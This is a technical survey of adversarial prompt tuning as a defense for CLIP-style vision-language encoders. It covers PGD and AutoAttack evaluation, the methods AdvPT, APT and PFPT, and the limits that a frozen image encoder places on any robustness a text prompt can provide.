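# Adversarial prompt tuning as a defense for CLIP-style vision-language encoders

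## CLIP, adversarial images and learned prompts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model from OpenAI that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP can sort images into categories without labeled examples, given only the categories' names. But an attacker can nearly always make it pick the wrong category by changing the pixels by amounts too small to see.

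Adversarial prompt tuning is a family of defenses against adversarial images. The defender keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a small extra input, called a prompt, that goes in alongside the text or the image. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP for its experiments because so many researchers use it as the standard backbone, even though it has larger and newer successors such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP-18B.

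### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on batches of captioned images raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It depends only on the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

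Classification needs no further training. The user writes one description per class, typically "a photo of a [CLASS].", and runs each through the text encoder. The results, the class vectors, need computing only once for a given set of classes. A new image goes through the image encoder, and the class whose vector lies closest in angle wins. This is zero-shot classification, since it uses no labeled example of any class. For an image embedding $f$ and class vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

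$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a limit that keeps it from falling below 0.01.

Suppose there are two classes, and an image has similarity 0.28 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.24 with "a photo of a dog". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28 and 24, so the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%. At a temperature of 1 it would be about 51%. The temperature changes the probabilities but not which class ranks first. Here, a similarity gap of only 0.04 produces the 98%. If a change to the image shifts its embedding so that the similarities become 0.25 and 0.27, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of about 88%.

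A small shift in the image embedding can change CLIP's prediction. When the embedding shifts by $\Delta$, the gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ changes by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\Delta$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the class vectors. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) uses this expression to analyze how CLIP's image-text relations drift. If two unit-length class vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (a made-up but unremarkable value), their difference has length 0.63, and turning the image embedding by less than four degrees in the worst direction is enough to close a gap of 0.04. Because the expression has two factors, a defender can try to limit the shift or to find class vectors for which it matters less.

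### Images built to mislead

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial image. If a classifier gets an image $x$ right, another image $z$ is adversarial when the classifier gets it wrong, it is a valid image, and its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the attack budget.

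Most papers in this literature use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore allows each value to change by up to one level. With a budget of 4/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

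Standard CLIP (the model as released, with no adversarial training) loses almost all its accuracy under such attacks. Cui and colleagues tested a version with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, a transformer that cuts the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Its average clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, was 65.60%. Its average robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack, was 0.35% at a budget of 2/255. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, accuracy fell from 87.33% to 0.08%. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports the same collapse at both budgets it tested. A defense therefore has to create robustness, since standard CLIP has almost none.

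The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of the field. It works like this:

1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct class falls.
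3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the pulling back, one round is

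$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. The number of rounds varies with the purpose. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, by Li, Guan and colleagues, presents APT, one of the founding examples of adversarial prompt tuning. They use 3 rounds to make training images and 100 to test the result. When $\epsilon$ is 4/255, each test round moves a pixel value by exactly one level.

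PGD searches for an adversarial image but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images from two small datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein found PGD less reliable against later defenses. A fixed step size can make it stall, and so can the usual cross-entropy loss. When the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying a classifier's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. CLIP divides its similarity scores by a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies them by 100, so attacks on CLIP could fail in the same way.

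Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the classifier. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13 of them. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

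On the defender's side, the standard answer is adversarial training: make adversarial images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under this perturbation. Since the worst perturbation depends on the current parameters, training has to keep generating new adversarial images as the model changes. For CLIP, $\theta$ can be the weights of the image encoder, as in the fine-tuning method TeCoA. Adversarial prompt tuning uses the same formula but optimizes the prompt instead.

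That substitution is drastic. Mądry and colleagues found experimentally that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and a prompt has very little. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of earlier prompt defenses. They argue that researchers adopted methods for improving ordinary accuracy without asking whether those methods had enough capacity for the harder task.

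### Where learned prompts came from

Learned prompts were developed because CLIP's accuracy depends on how the user words the class descriptions, and no one can reliably predict which wording will work. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one object dataset by more than five points.

Their solution, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors. The text encoder never sees letters anyway. It receives one vector of 512 numbers per token, and CoOp supplies vectors that need not correspond to any real word:

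$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\mathrm{CLASS}_i]$$

All classes can share the same $M$ vectors, or each can have its own set, which Zhou and colleagues found useful for some datasets with very similar classes. Training computes the classification loss on a few labeled images and sends the gradient back through the text encoder to the vectors. Both encoders stay frozen (their weights don't change). With 16 shots (labeled training images per class), CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets, and by over 45 points on satellite photographs.

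*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) showed that CoOp's learned prompt vectors fit the training classes but generalize poorly to other classes in the same dataset. It also proposed CoCoOp, in which a small network adjusts the prompt for each image, which recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Other researchers applied the idea to images. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of tokens, one per patch, so extra tokens can be added. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) add learned tokens either at the first layer only or as a new set at every layer, and train them together with a small output layer. The version with tokens at every layer outperformed retraining the whole network on 20 of 24 tasks. That comparison used an ordinary image classifier, not CLIP. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey,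 lists many later variants, including some that generate separate tokens for each image.

MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning; Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) inserts learned tokens into the first nine layers of both of CLIP's encoders. A learned linear map computes the image tokens from the text tokens, so the two sets are learned together. Khattak and colleagues point out that CoOp and CoCoOp leave CLIP's image embeddings unchanged, since neither method changes the image encoder.

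Khattak and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets, training on some of the classes (base) with 16 shots and then testing on those and on the remainder (novel):

| Method | What it learns | Learned parameters | Accuracy, base classes | Accuracy, novel classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | nothing | 0 | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| CoOp | text vectors | 2,048 | 82.69% | 63.22% |
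| CoCoOp | text vectors and a small network | 35,360 | 80.47% | 71.69% |
| MaPLe | linked text and image tokens | 3.55 million | 82.28% | 75.14% |

On novel classes, CoOp scores 11 points below untuned CLIP, and even MaPLe scores less than a point above it. Most of MaPLe's parameters are in the linear maps that link its two sets of prompt tokens. Learning the two sets independently, without the maps, took 31,488 parameters and reached 82.15% on base classes and 74.07% on novel classes, so linking them adds about one point on novel classes.

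All of this concerns clean accuracy. Some of these papers use "robustness" to mean accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images, but their experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

### Why leave the weights alone

Freezing the encoder is attractive partly because it leaves so few parameters to train. CoOp's 2,048 trained parameters equal 0.002% of CLIP's total. Jia and colleagues report that 50 visual tokens add 0.04% to a transformer of 86 million parameters if inserted only at the first layer, and 0.53% if inserted at every layer. With so few parameters to fit, Zhou and colleagues found that one or two labeled images per class can be enough to beat a hand-written text prompt. One copy of the encoder can also serve any number of tasks, each with its own small prompt. For their 24 tasks, Jia and colleagues needed storage equal to 1.18 copies of the network, compared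 with 24.02 copies when they retrained the network separately for each task.

Li and colleagues add that retraining the weights can distort what the model learned from its original data and make it less accurate on images unlike those in the new training set.

The main argument given for these defenses is that they save computation. Chen and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights impractical at the scale of modern models. That is easy to believe for a model with billions of parameters, but less convincing for the models used in the experiments, which are mostly small versions of CLIP. Cui and colleagues, for example, compare seven ways of adversarially fine-tuning one of them on ImageNet. Freezing the weights also saves less computation than one might expect from the parameter counts, because PGD still has to send gradients back through the entire image encoder to the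 pixels in every round, for every new adversarial image.

### What the attacker can do and know

A robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Here the attacker may change only the image, within an ℓ∞ budget. The defender controls the class names, the text prompt and any visual prompt. Stickers, rotations and tampering with the text fall outside this setting, and good results within it do not automatically carry over to them.

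Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. CLIP's weights are public, so it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has both encoders. The learned prompt may then be the only secret part of the classifier. In AdvPT, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker had only the image encoder and pushed the image's embedding away from its original position, regardless of the classes. In their later method, NAP-Tuning, the attacker also has the text encoder and the learned prompt, and can directly target the deployed model's decision. Li and colleagues likewise let the attacker use the inference prompt (the one in the deployed model) as the attack prompt (the one for computing the perturbation). The choice of attack prompt affects how much damage the attack does.

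When a defense adapts the prompt to each test image, the prompt depends on the perturbation, so an attacker cannot rely on knowing a fixed prompt in advance. A static attack ignores the defense and optimizes the perturbation against the undefended model. An adaptive attack anticipates how the defense will respond to the altered image and chooses the perturbation accordingly. Adaptive attacks make evaluation more work, but a defense tested only against static attacks may score well because those attacks did not account for it.

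## Learning a robust text prompt

CoOp learns the context around the class name from clean images. Adversarial prompt tuning began as the same procedure run on adversarial images, which makes it a defense. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvPT in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, and Li and colleagues followed with APT in 2024. Both methods freeze CLIP's two encoders and learn only a text prompt. They differ mainly in when they compute the attacks. AdvPT attacks each training image once, before training, while APT attacks it again each time it is used in training.

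### AdvPT: one attack per training image

AdvPT works like this:

1. Attack every training image with ten rounds of PGD at a budget of 8/255.
2. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and store their embeddings in a table, the adversarial embedding bank. Training no longer needs the image encoder after this.
3. Place 32 learnable vectors, the same for all classes, in front of each class name, and run the text encoder to get the class vectors.
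4. Draw a batch of embeddings from the bank, compare them with all the class vectors, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the frozen text encoder to the 32 vectors, update them, and return to step 3.

The attack in step 1 uses no text and no labels. It simply pushes the image's embedding as far as it can from where it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which normally compares two probability distributions. If $E$ is the image encoder, $x_n$ a training image with label $y_n$, and $w_k(V)$ the class vector that the learned vectors $V$ produce for class $k$, the bank holds

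$$e_n' = E(x_n'), \qquad x_n' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x_n\|_\infty \le 8/255} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(E(x_n),\,E(x')\big)$$

and training then solves

$$\min_V\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_n', w_{y_n}(V))/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(e_n', w_k(V))/\tau)}$$

The learned vectors appear only in the second formula, so changing them doesn't affect the bank, and it never needs to be recomputed. Zhang and colleagues train for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on most datasets. Repeating the ten-round attack in every epoch would take 1,000 rounds per image, instead of the ten that AdvPT takes. The bank is also small, because it replaces each image of about 150,000 numbers with an embedding of 512.

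Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT on standard CLIP in two sizes. These are the averages over their eight datasets:

| Image encoder and prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 16/255 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, hand-written | 66.8% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, AdvPT | 77.0% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| ViT-L/14, hand-written | 73.7% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14, AdvPT | 84.3% | 52.2% | 15.3% |

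In the PGD column, standard CLIP with a hand-written prompt keeps 13.6% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, which is surprisingly high given that Cui and colleagues measured 0.35% at an eighth of that budget. The models and datasets differ somewhat, but the likelier explanation is that this PGD attack is weak. Like the attack used to fill the bank, it pushes the embedding away from its original position without optimizing for misclassification, so some of the perturbed images are still classified correctly. AutoAttack optimizes for misclassification directly, and it reduces the hand-written prompt's accuracy to zero. In both tests the attacker did not know the learned prompt, which makes AdvPT look more robust than it is.

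Some of the gain also comes from better classification in general. AdvPT raises clean accuracy by about ten points, as one would expect from any prompt tuned to a dataset, and a classifier that fits the dataset better will usually get more attacked images right too. An experiment with random rescaling, an older defense that resizes the image before classifying it, supports this explanation. Under the same PGD attack on ViT-B/16, rescaling with a hand-written prompt averaged 58.8% accuracy, well above AdvPT's 37.0%. Rescaling combined with AdvPT reached 74.5%, close to AdvPT's accuracy on clean images. Rescaling probably removes most of the harm from this attack, and the learned prompt then raises accuracy further because it fits the dataset better.

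Zhang and colleagues also compared AdvPT's training time with that of adversarially training the image encoder, using a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With ViT-B/16, AdvPT took roughly 1,500 seconds, including the time to build the bank, and adversarial training took about 25,000. They put the overall advantage at more than 100-fold, apparently by multiplying a tenfold saving in time by a tenfold lead in robust accuracy. The accuracy lead should not count if the baseline failed, as it seems to have.

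The baseline's robust accuracy stayed between about 3% and 6%, while unmodified CLIP with a hand-written prompt scored 24.4% on the same dataset. The time saving is real but smaller than these figures suggest. In their later NAP-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues trained every method for the same number of epochs, with the same batch size and GPU. AdvPT took 34 minutes, while TeCoA, which fine-tunes the encoder, took 123 minutes, or 3.6 times as long.

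### APT: a new attack at every step

Li and colleagues first observed that a prompt's wording alone affects robustness. They tried six prompts on 11 datasets, each time letting the attacker use whichever of the six did the most damage. Average robust accuracy was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a [CLASS]" and 8.53% with four strings of random letters before the class name. The range is only about two points, but nobody had chosen these prompts for robustness, so a prompt trained for it might do much better.

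APT looks for such a prompt with the min-max formula of adversarial training, applied to the context vectors $V$:

$$\min_{V}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, t(V),\, y)\right]$$

Here $t(V)$ is the full set of class descriptions built from the current vectors. Unlike in AdvPT, $V$ appears inside the maximization, so the worst perturbation changes whenever the prompt does. One training step goes as follows:

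1. Take a batch of 32 clean images and build the class vectors from the current prompt.
2. Attack the images with three rounds of PGD, each with a step size of two thirds of the budget, to raise the classification loss under this prompt.
3. Classify the attacked images with the same prompt and compute the loss.
4. Send the gradient back through the text encoder, update the context vectors, and throw the attacked images away.

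Each APT batch therefore requires three forward and backward passes through the image encoder for the attack, plus one more forward pass for the update. AdvPT's training loop doesn't run the image encoder at all. On most datasets, APT trains for 50 epochs with one shot and 200 epochs with 16 shots.

As in CoOp, the context can be shared across classes or specific to each class. A shared context of 16 vectors has 8,192 parameters, regardless of the dataset. Class-specific contexts of the same length have that many parameters per class, which makes about 82,000 for a satellite-image dataset with ten classes and 8.2 million for ImageNet's thousand. The position of the class name among the vectors makes no real difference.

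Li and colleagues did not use standard CLIP. Their image encoder was a robust backbone, meaning that its weights had already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, in this case with TeCoA on ImageNet. On standard CLIP, APT brought no improvement or collapsed during training. The following averages over 11 datasets are for a budget of 4/255, with an attacker who knows the learned prompt. The hand-written prompt, which needs no training, scores 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust. For APT, each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

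| Shots | APT, shared context | APT, class-specific context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.1% / 11.4% | 28.1% / 8.1% |
| 4 | 41.8% / 15.2% | 41.9% / 14.4% |
| 16 | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.2% / 20.7% |
| All | 54.9% / 24.8% | 59.4% / 27.0% |

("All" means 100 images per class for ImageNet, where Li and colleagues lacked the computing power for the full set.)

With one shot, the class-specific context does worse than the hand-written prompt on both measures. It overfits because it has 8,192 numbers to fit for each class and only one image of that class. The shared context fits 8,192 numbers in total, using all the images. The two contexts perform about equally at 4 shots, and the class-specific one does better at 16 or more. But on a dataset of flowers the class-specific context does better at every data size, and on ImageNet the shared one always does. Only a shared context can be used for classes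 that were absent from training.

The gains are larger at the smaller budget of 1/255. The hand-written prompt has 45.2% clean accuracy and 32.1% robust accuracy, while class-specific APT trained on all the data reaches 73.5% and 57.1%. A linear classifier on the same frozen image encoder, trained on the same data, matches APT's robustness almost exactly but has lower clean accuracy.

The gains vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. They are very large on flowers and satellite images, but on ImageNet, a shared context trained with 16 shots adds only 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. TeCoA had already trained the image encoder on all of ImageNet with the hand-written prompt, so a new prompt had little left to correct.

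As with AdvPT, some of APT's improvement comes from ordinary tuning. Li and colleagues checked this by training a shared context on clean images, as CoOp does, with the same robust backbone and 16 shots. APT's prompt was more robust than this one on every dataset, by 3.5 to 16.8 points and by 6.9 on average, but its accuracy on clean images was 3.8 points lower on average. On cars, food and aircraft, it lost more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness. APT's total gain in robustness over the hand-written prompt is about ten points, so roughly three of them would have come from tuning on clean images.

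### A single learned word

The title of the APT paper, *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, refers to an experiment with a context of length one. The prompt is then one vector, learned separately for each dataset, followed by the class name. Averaged over the 11 datasets at 4/255, it beat the hand-written prompts by 13 points in clean accuracy and 8.5 in robust accuracy.

Using more context vectors helps when all classes share them. With 16 shots, one shared vector gives 43.6% clean and 16.8% robust accuracy, four give 48.1% and 18.6%, and sixteen give 51.1% and 20.2%. Accuracy hardly changes with more vectors when each class has its own context, and one vector per class already reaches 53.8% and 20.8%. On any dataset with more than 16 classes, one vector per class already means more learned parameters than a shared context of 16 vectors. Zhang and colleagues varied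 the number of vectors in AdvPT from 1 to 50 and found no such dependence on the number of vectors, but they tried this on only one dataset.

### Why the training attack has to keep up

APT's most informative ablation varies the prompt used to attack the training images. In one version, Li and colleagues always used "a photo of a [CLASS]", even as the learned prompt changed. The attacked images then stay the same throughout training, so their embeddings can be cached, as in AdvPT. With a shared context and 16 shots, the resulting prompt had a robust accuracy of 12.3%, compared with 20.2% when they regenerated the attacks. With class-specific contexts, the figures were 11.1% and 20.7%. The hand-written prompt scored 10.3%, so the fixed attack achieved about a fifth of the gain from regenerated attacks for shared contexts and less than a tenth for class-specific ones.

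Training the prompt on fixed attacks may even be worse than training it on clean images. Subtracting the average differences above from APT's scores gives the prompt trained on clean images about 13.3% robust accuracy and 54.9% clean accuracy. The prompt trained on fixed attacks has 12.3% robust accuracy and 44.4% clean accuracy.

Regenerating the attack during training helps because the damage done by a shift $\Delta$ in the image embedding, $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\Delta$, depends on the class vectors, which change with the prompt. A fixed attack supplies shifts that are harmful under the old class vectors. Training can make these shifts harmless by turning $w_i - w_j$ until it is nearly perpendicular to them. This lowers the training loss without making the classifier much safer, since an attacker who knows the new class vectors can compute a new shift. Regenerating the attack prevents this by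 training each new prompt on perturbations computed against it.

Li and colleagues tried to strengthen the training attack further by perturbing the prompt's word vectors along with the image, but this helped little. Small text perturbations gave the same results as the regenerated image attack, and the largest ones lowered robust accuracy to 18.0%. They kept the image-only attack, which takes less compute.

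The ablation also counts against AdvPT, whose prompt learns from a fixed bank of perturbations generated without reference to that prompt. It is not a direct test, since APT's fixed attack attacks the correct class through a text prompt and AdvPT's uses no text. But AdvPT's perturbations are even less related to the learned prompt, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better. When Zhang and colleagues later tested AdvPT on ViT-B/16 against an attacker who knew the prompt, it scored 4.4% under PGD at only 1/255, below undefended CLIP's 6.0%. This is consistent with the fixed bank being the problem but doesn't prove it, because the encoder was standard CLIP, on which APT also fails. Running AdvPT on a robust backbone, with and without regenerating the bank, would separate the effects of the bank and the encoder.

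### Searching for real words

Using a learned vector requires access to the inside of the text encoder, at the point where words have become numbers, because the vector can't be typed as text. In *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CoOp, tried to avoid this by searching for real vocabulary entries to add to the prompt. Their method, parameter-free prompt tuning (PFPT), keeps "a photo of a [CLASS]" and typically appends 16 "defense tokens", which are words or word fragments, so only a line of text needs to be saved.

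CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 entries, so there are about $10^{75}$ ways to fill 16 positions. PFPT narrows the search in two steps:

1. For each position separately, compute the gradient of the loss on attacked images with respect to the choice of token. Use it to rank the whole vocabulary by how much each entry should help, and keep the top few.
2. Combine the first-ranked tokens of all positions into one candidate, the second-ranked into another, and so on. Score every candidate and keep the best.

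The score in step 2 combines accuracy on attacked images with a penalty for changing the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class of a clean image. The penalty is meant to keep the added words from altering the prompt's meaning. Pairing tokens by rank keeps the search fast but leaves nearly all combinations untried, including any in which a low-ranked word works well with its neighbors.

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of robust backbone as Li and colleagues, and their attacker also knew the full prompt. They report that PFPT beats APT, but the baseline they call APT is not the original method. To compare words with words, they replaced each of APT's learned vectors with the nearest vocabulary entry. The original scores tell a different story. As before, each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy at 4/255:

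| Prompt | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PFPT | 36.4% / 12.6% | 37.8% / 13.3% | 37.6% / 13.8% |
| APT, vectors replaced by nearest words | 33.7% / 10.7% | 34.7% / 10.7% | 34.3% / 11.2% |
| APT, original shared context | 33.1% / 11.4% | 41.8% / 15.2% | 51.1% / 20.2% |

The scores for the original APT come from a different paper, but the two papers' hand-written prompts score within half a point of each other, so the comparison should be fair. With one image per class, real words do slightly better than learned vectors, perhaps because a limited vocabulary reduces overfitting. With more data, PFPT barely improves, and APT scores far higher. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the words do not form a coherent sentence and that each dataset needs its own set of words.

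### What the nearest words reveal

Both founding papers list the vocabulary entries closest to their learned vectors to see what the prompt had learned. The lists are mostly nonsense. Li and colleagues' single learned word is closest to "wannabe" for flowers, "fires" for cars and "strategic" for aircraft. Their longer prompt for food photographs includes "yourselves", "blocker" and "councillor", and the one for textures includes "popefrancis". AdvPT's food prompt includes "pancreatic". Some of the closest entries are not in Latin letters.

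Zhang and colleagues think the strangeness corresponds to the "non-robust features" of adversarial images, which are patterns that help a model classify but mean nothing to people. Li and colleagues suggest that APT may have learned something beyond human vocabulary. There is little evidence for either interpretation. Every vector has a nearest word, however distant, and Li and colleagues point out that no one has established how close a word must be to count as a faithful translation. The distances in their lists range from 0.67 to 2.21, with "popefrancis" the farthest.

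PFPT's baseline is a better test of whether the nearest words capture what the vectors do, though Zhou and colleagues did not intend it as one. If the words did capture this, replacing the vectors with them should preserve most of the benefit. At 16 shots, APT's vectors add about 18 points of clean accuracy and 10 of robust accuracy to the hand-written prompt, while their nearest words add only 1.4 and 1.2. Almost all of the benefit is lost in the replacement, so reading the words reveals very little about how the defense works.

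### How later papers place the two methods

Later researchers treat AdvPT and APT as starting points. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues list three limitations of their own AdvPT: it prompts only the text encoder, it adds the prompt only at the input, and it changes the training loss when it should have changed the architecture. *TAME* (2026) uses the name APT for the whole family and divides it into four designs, one that prompts only the text encoder, one that prompts only the image encoder, and two that prompt both. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists the family as one of three kinds of defense for CLIP, along with adversarial fine-tuning and test-time methods.

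APT has lasted better as a baseline. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared it with their own text-only method, ADAPT, training both on 16 images per class with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Average robust accuracy on the classes seen in training was 27.40% for APT and 27.48% for ADAPT. ADAPT's clean accuracy on those classes was 1.4 points higher, and its larger gains were on classes that neither method had seen.

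## What a text prompt can change when the image encoder is frozen

Chen and colleagues found a near-tie between APT and ADAPT. One likely reason is that a text prompt controls only one part of the classifier, the class vectors. The text never enters the image encoder, so changing the prompt doesn't change the embedding of an image or of any altered copy of it. How much prompt tuning can achieve therefore depends on how far an attacker can move the image embeddings.

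### The embeddings an attacker can reach

Let $E$ be the image encoder, with its outputs scaled to length 1. For an image $x$ and an attack budget $\epsilon$, the reachable set contains every embedding that the attacker can produce:

$$R(x) = \{E(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

An image of class $y$ is safe if its own class vector scores highest everywhere in this set:

$$w_y(V)\cdot z > w_j(V)\cdot z \quad \text{for all } z \in R(x) \text{ and all } j \ne y$$

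The prompt $V$ affects only the class vectors. The reachable set depends on the image, the encoder and the budget, so no prompt can shrink it.

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog have reachable sets with a point $z$ in common. The attacker can alter either picture until its embedding is $z$. The classifier's only image input is $z$, so it gives both altered pictures the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. No text prompt can protect both pictures, and neither can any other classifier that uses the same frozen encoder.

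In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) draw a graph that connects two images of different classes whenever an attacker can give them the same features. A classifier's probabilities of labeling two connected images correctly under attack cannot add up to more than 1. From the whole graph, they compute the lowest loss that any classifier on top of the frozen encoder could have.

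The graph comes from *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), which applied it to the images themselves. At a budget of 4/255, two images can become identical only if they differ by at most 8/255 in every pixel value, which practically never happens with an image of a cat and an image of a dog. Embeddings can coincide much more easily, because CLIP's encoder compresses images so heavily that many different ones can have the same embedding.

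### An example with two images

In two dimensions, an embedding of length 1 is determined by its angle. In this example, the cat picture is at 20° and the dog picture is at 70°. The boundary between the classes lies halfway between their text vectors, so a prompt that puts "cat" at 0° and "dog" at 50° creates a boundary at 25°. The table shows the outcome for different boundaries when the attacker can turn each picture's embedding by up to 30° or 10° in either direction.

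| Reach | Boundary | Cat picture | Dog picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 35° | fails | safe |
| 30° | 45° | fails | fails |
| 30° | 55° | safe | fails |
| 10° | 25° | fails | safe |
| 10° | 45° | safe | safe |

With a reach of 30°, the cat's set runs from −10° to 50° and the dog's from 40° to 100°. Protecting the cat requires a boundary above 50°, and protecting the dog requires one below 40°, so no boundary protects both.

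With a reach of 10°, the sets run from 10° to 30° and from 60° to 80°. The boundary at 25° classifies both unaltered pictures correctly, but the attacker can move the cat picture across it to 30°. A better prompt might move the class vectors to 10° and 80°, which puts the boundary at 45° and makes both pictures safe. Adversarial tuning of a text prompt can make this kind of correction, and it can work here if the reach is below 25°, half the angle between the pictures.

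On real datasets, keeping the reachable sets apart isn't always enough. Each class has only one vector, so its region can't have gaps. If two cat images lie at 20° and 80° and a dog image lies at 50°, no pair of class vectors classifies all three correctly, even without an attack. The class vectors must also come from the text encoder, which may not be able to produce the vectors needed for a good boundary. A shared context is especially limited because any change to it moves all the class vectors at once.

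There is also a condition that guarantees safety. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove it for any linear classifier on top of a fixed encoder. In CLIP's terms, an image is safe if every allowed perturbation satisfies

$$\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\| \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot E(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

The left side is how far the attack moves the embedding, which depends on the encoder. The right side is the distance from the original embedding to the nearest boundary, and the prompt can increase this distance. With a similarity gap of 0.04 and class vectors 0.63 apart, as in the earlier example, the distance is about 0.063. A longer shift changes the prediction only if its direction takes it across a boundary, so an image can fail the condition and still be safe. Nern and colleagues found such images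 in their experiments, and every image that met the condition withstood the attack.

### Standard and robust encoders

If standard CLIP's reachable sets are large and overlap heavily, text prompts should fail to make it robust, as APT did. Li and colleagues report that learned visual prompts and a trained linear layer failed too, and suggest that these methods have too few parameters. Parameter count can't fully explain the failure of text prompts, since the same number of parameters is enough for large gains on a robust backbone. A text prompt of any size also produces only one vector per class.

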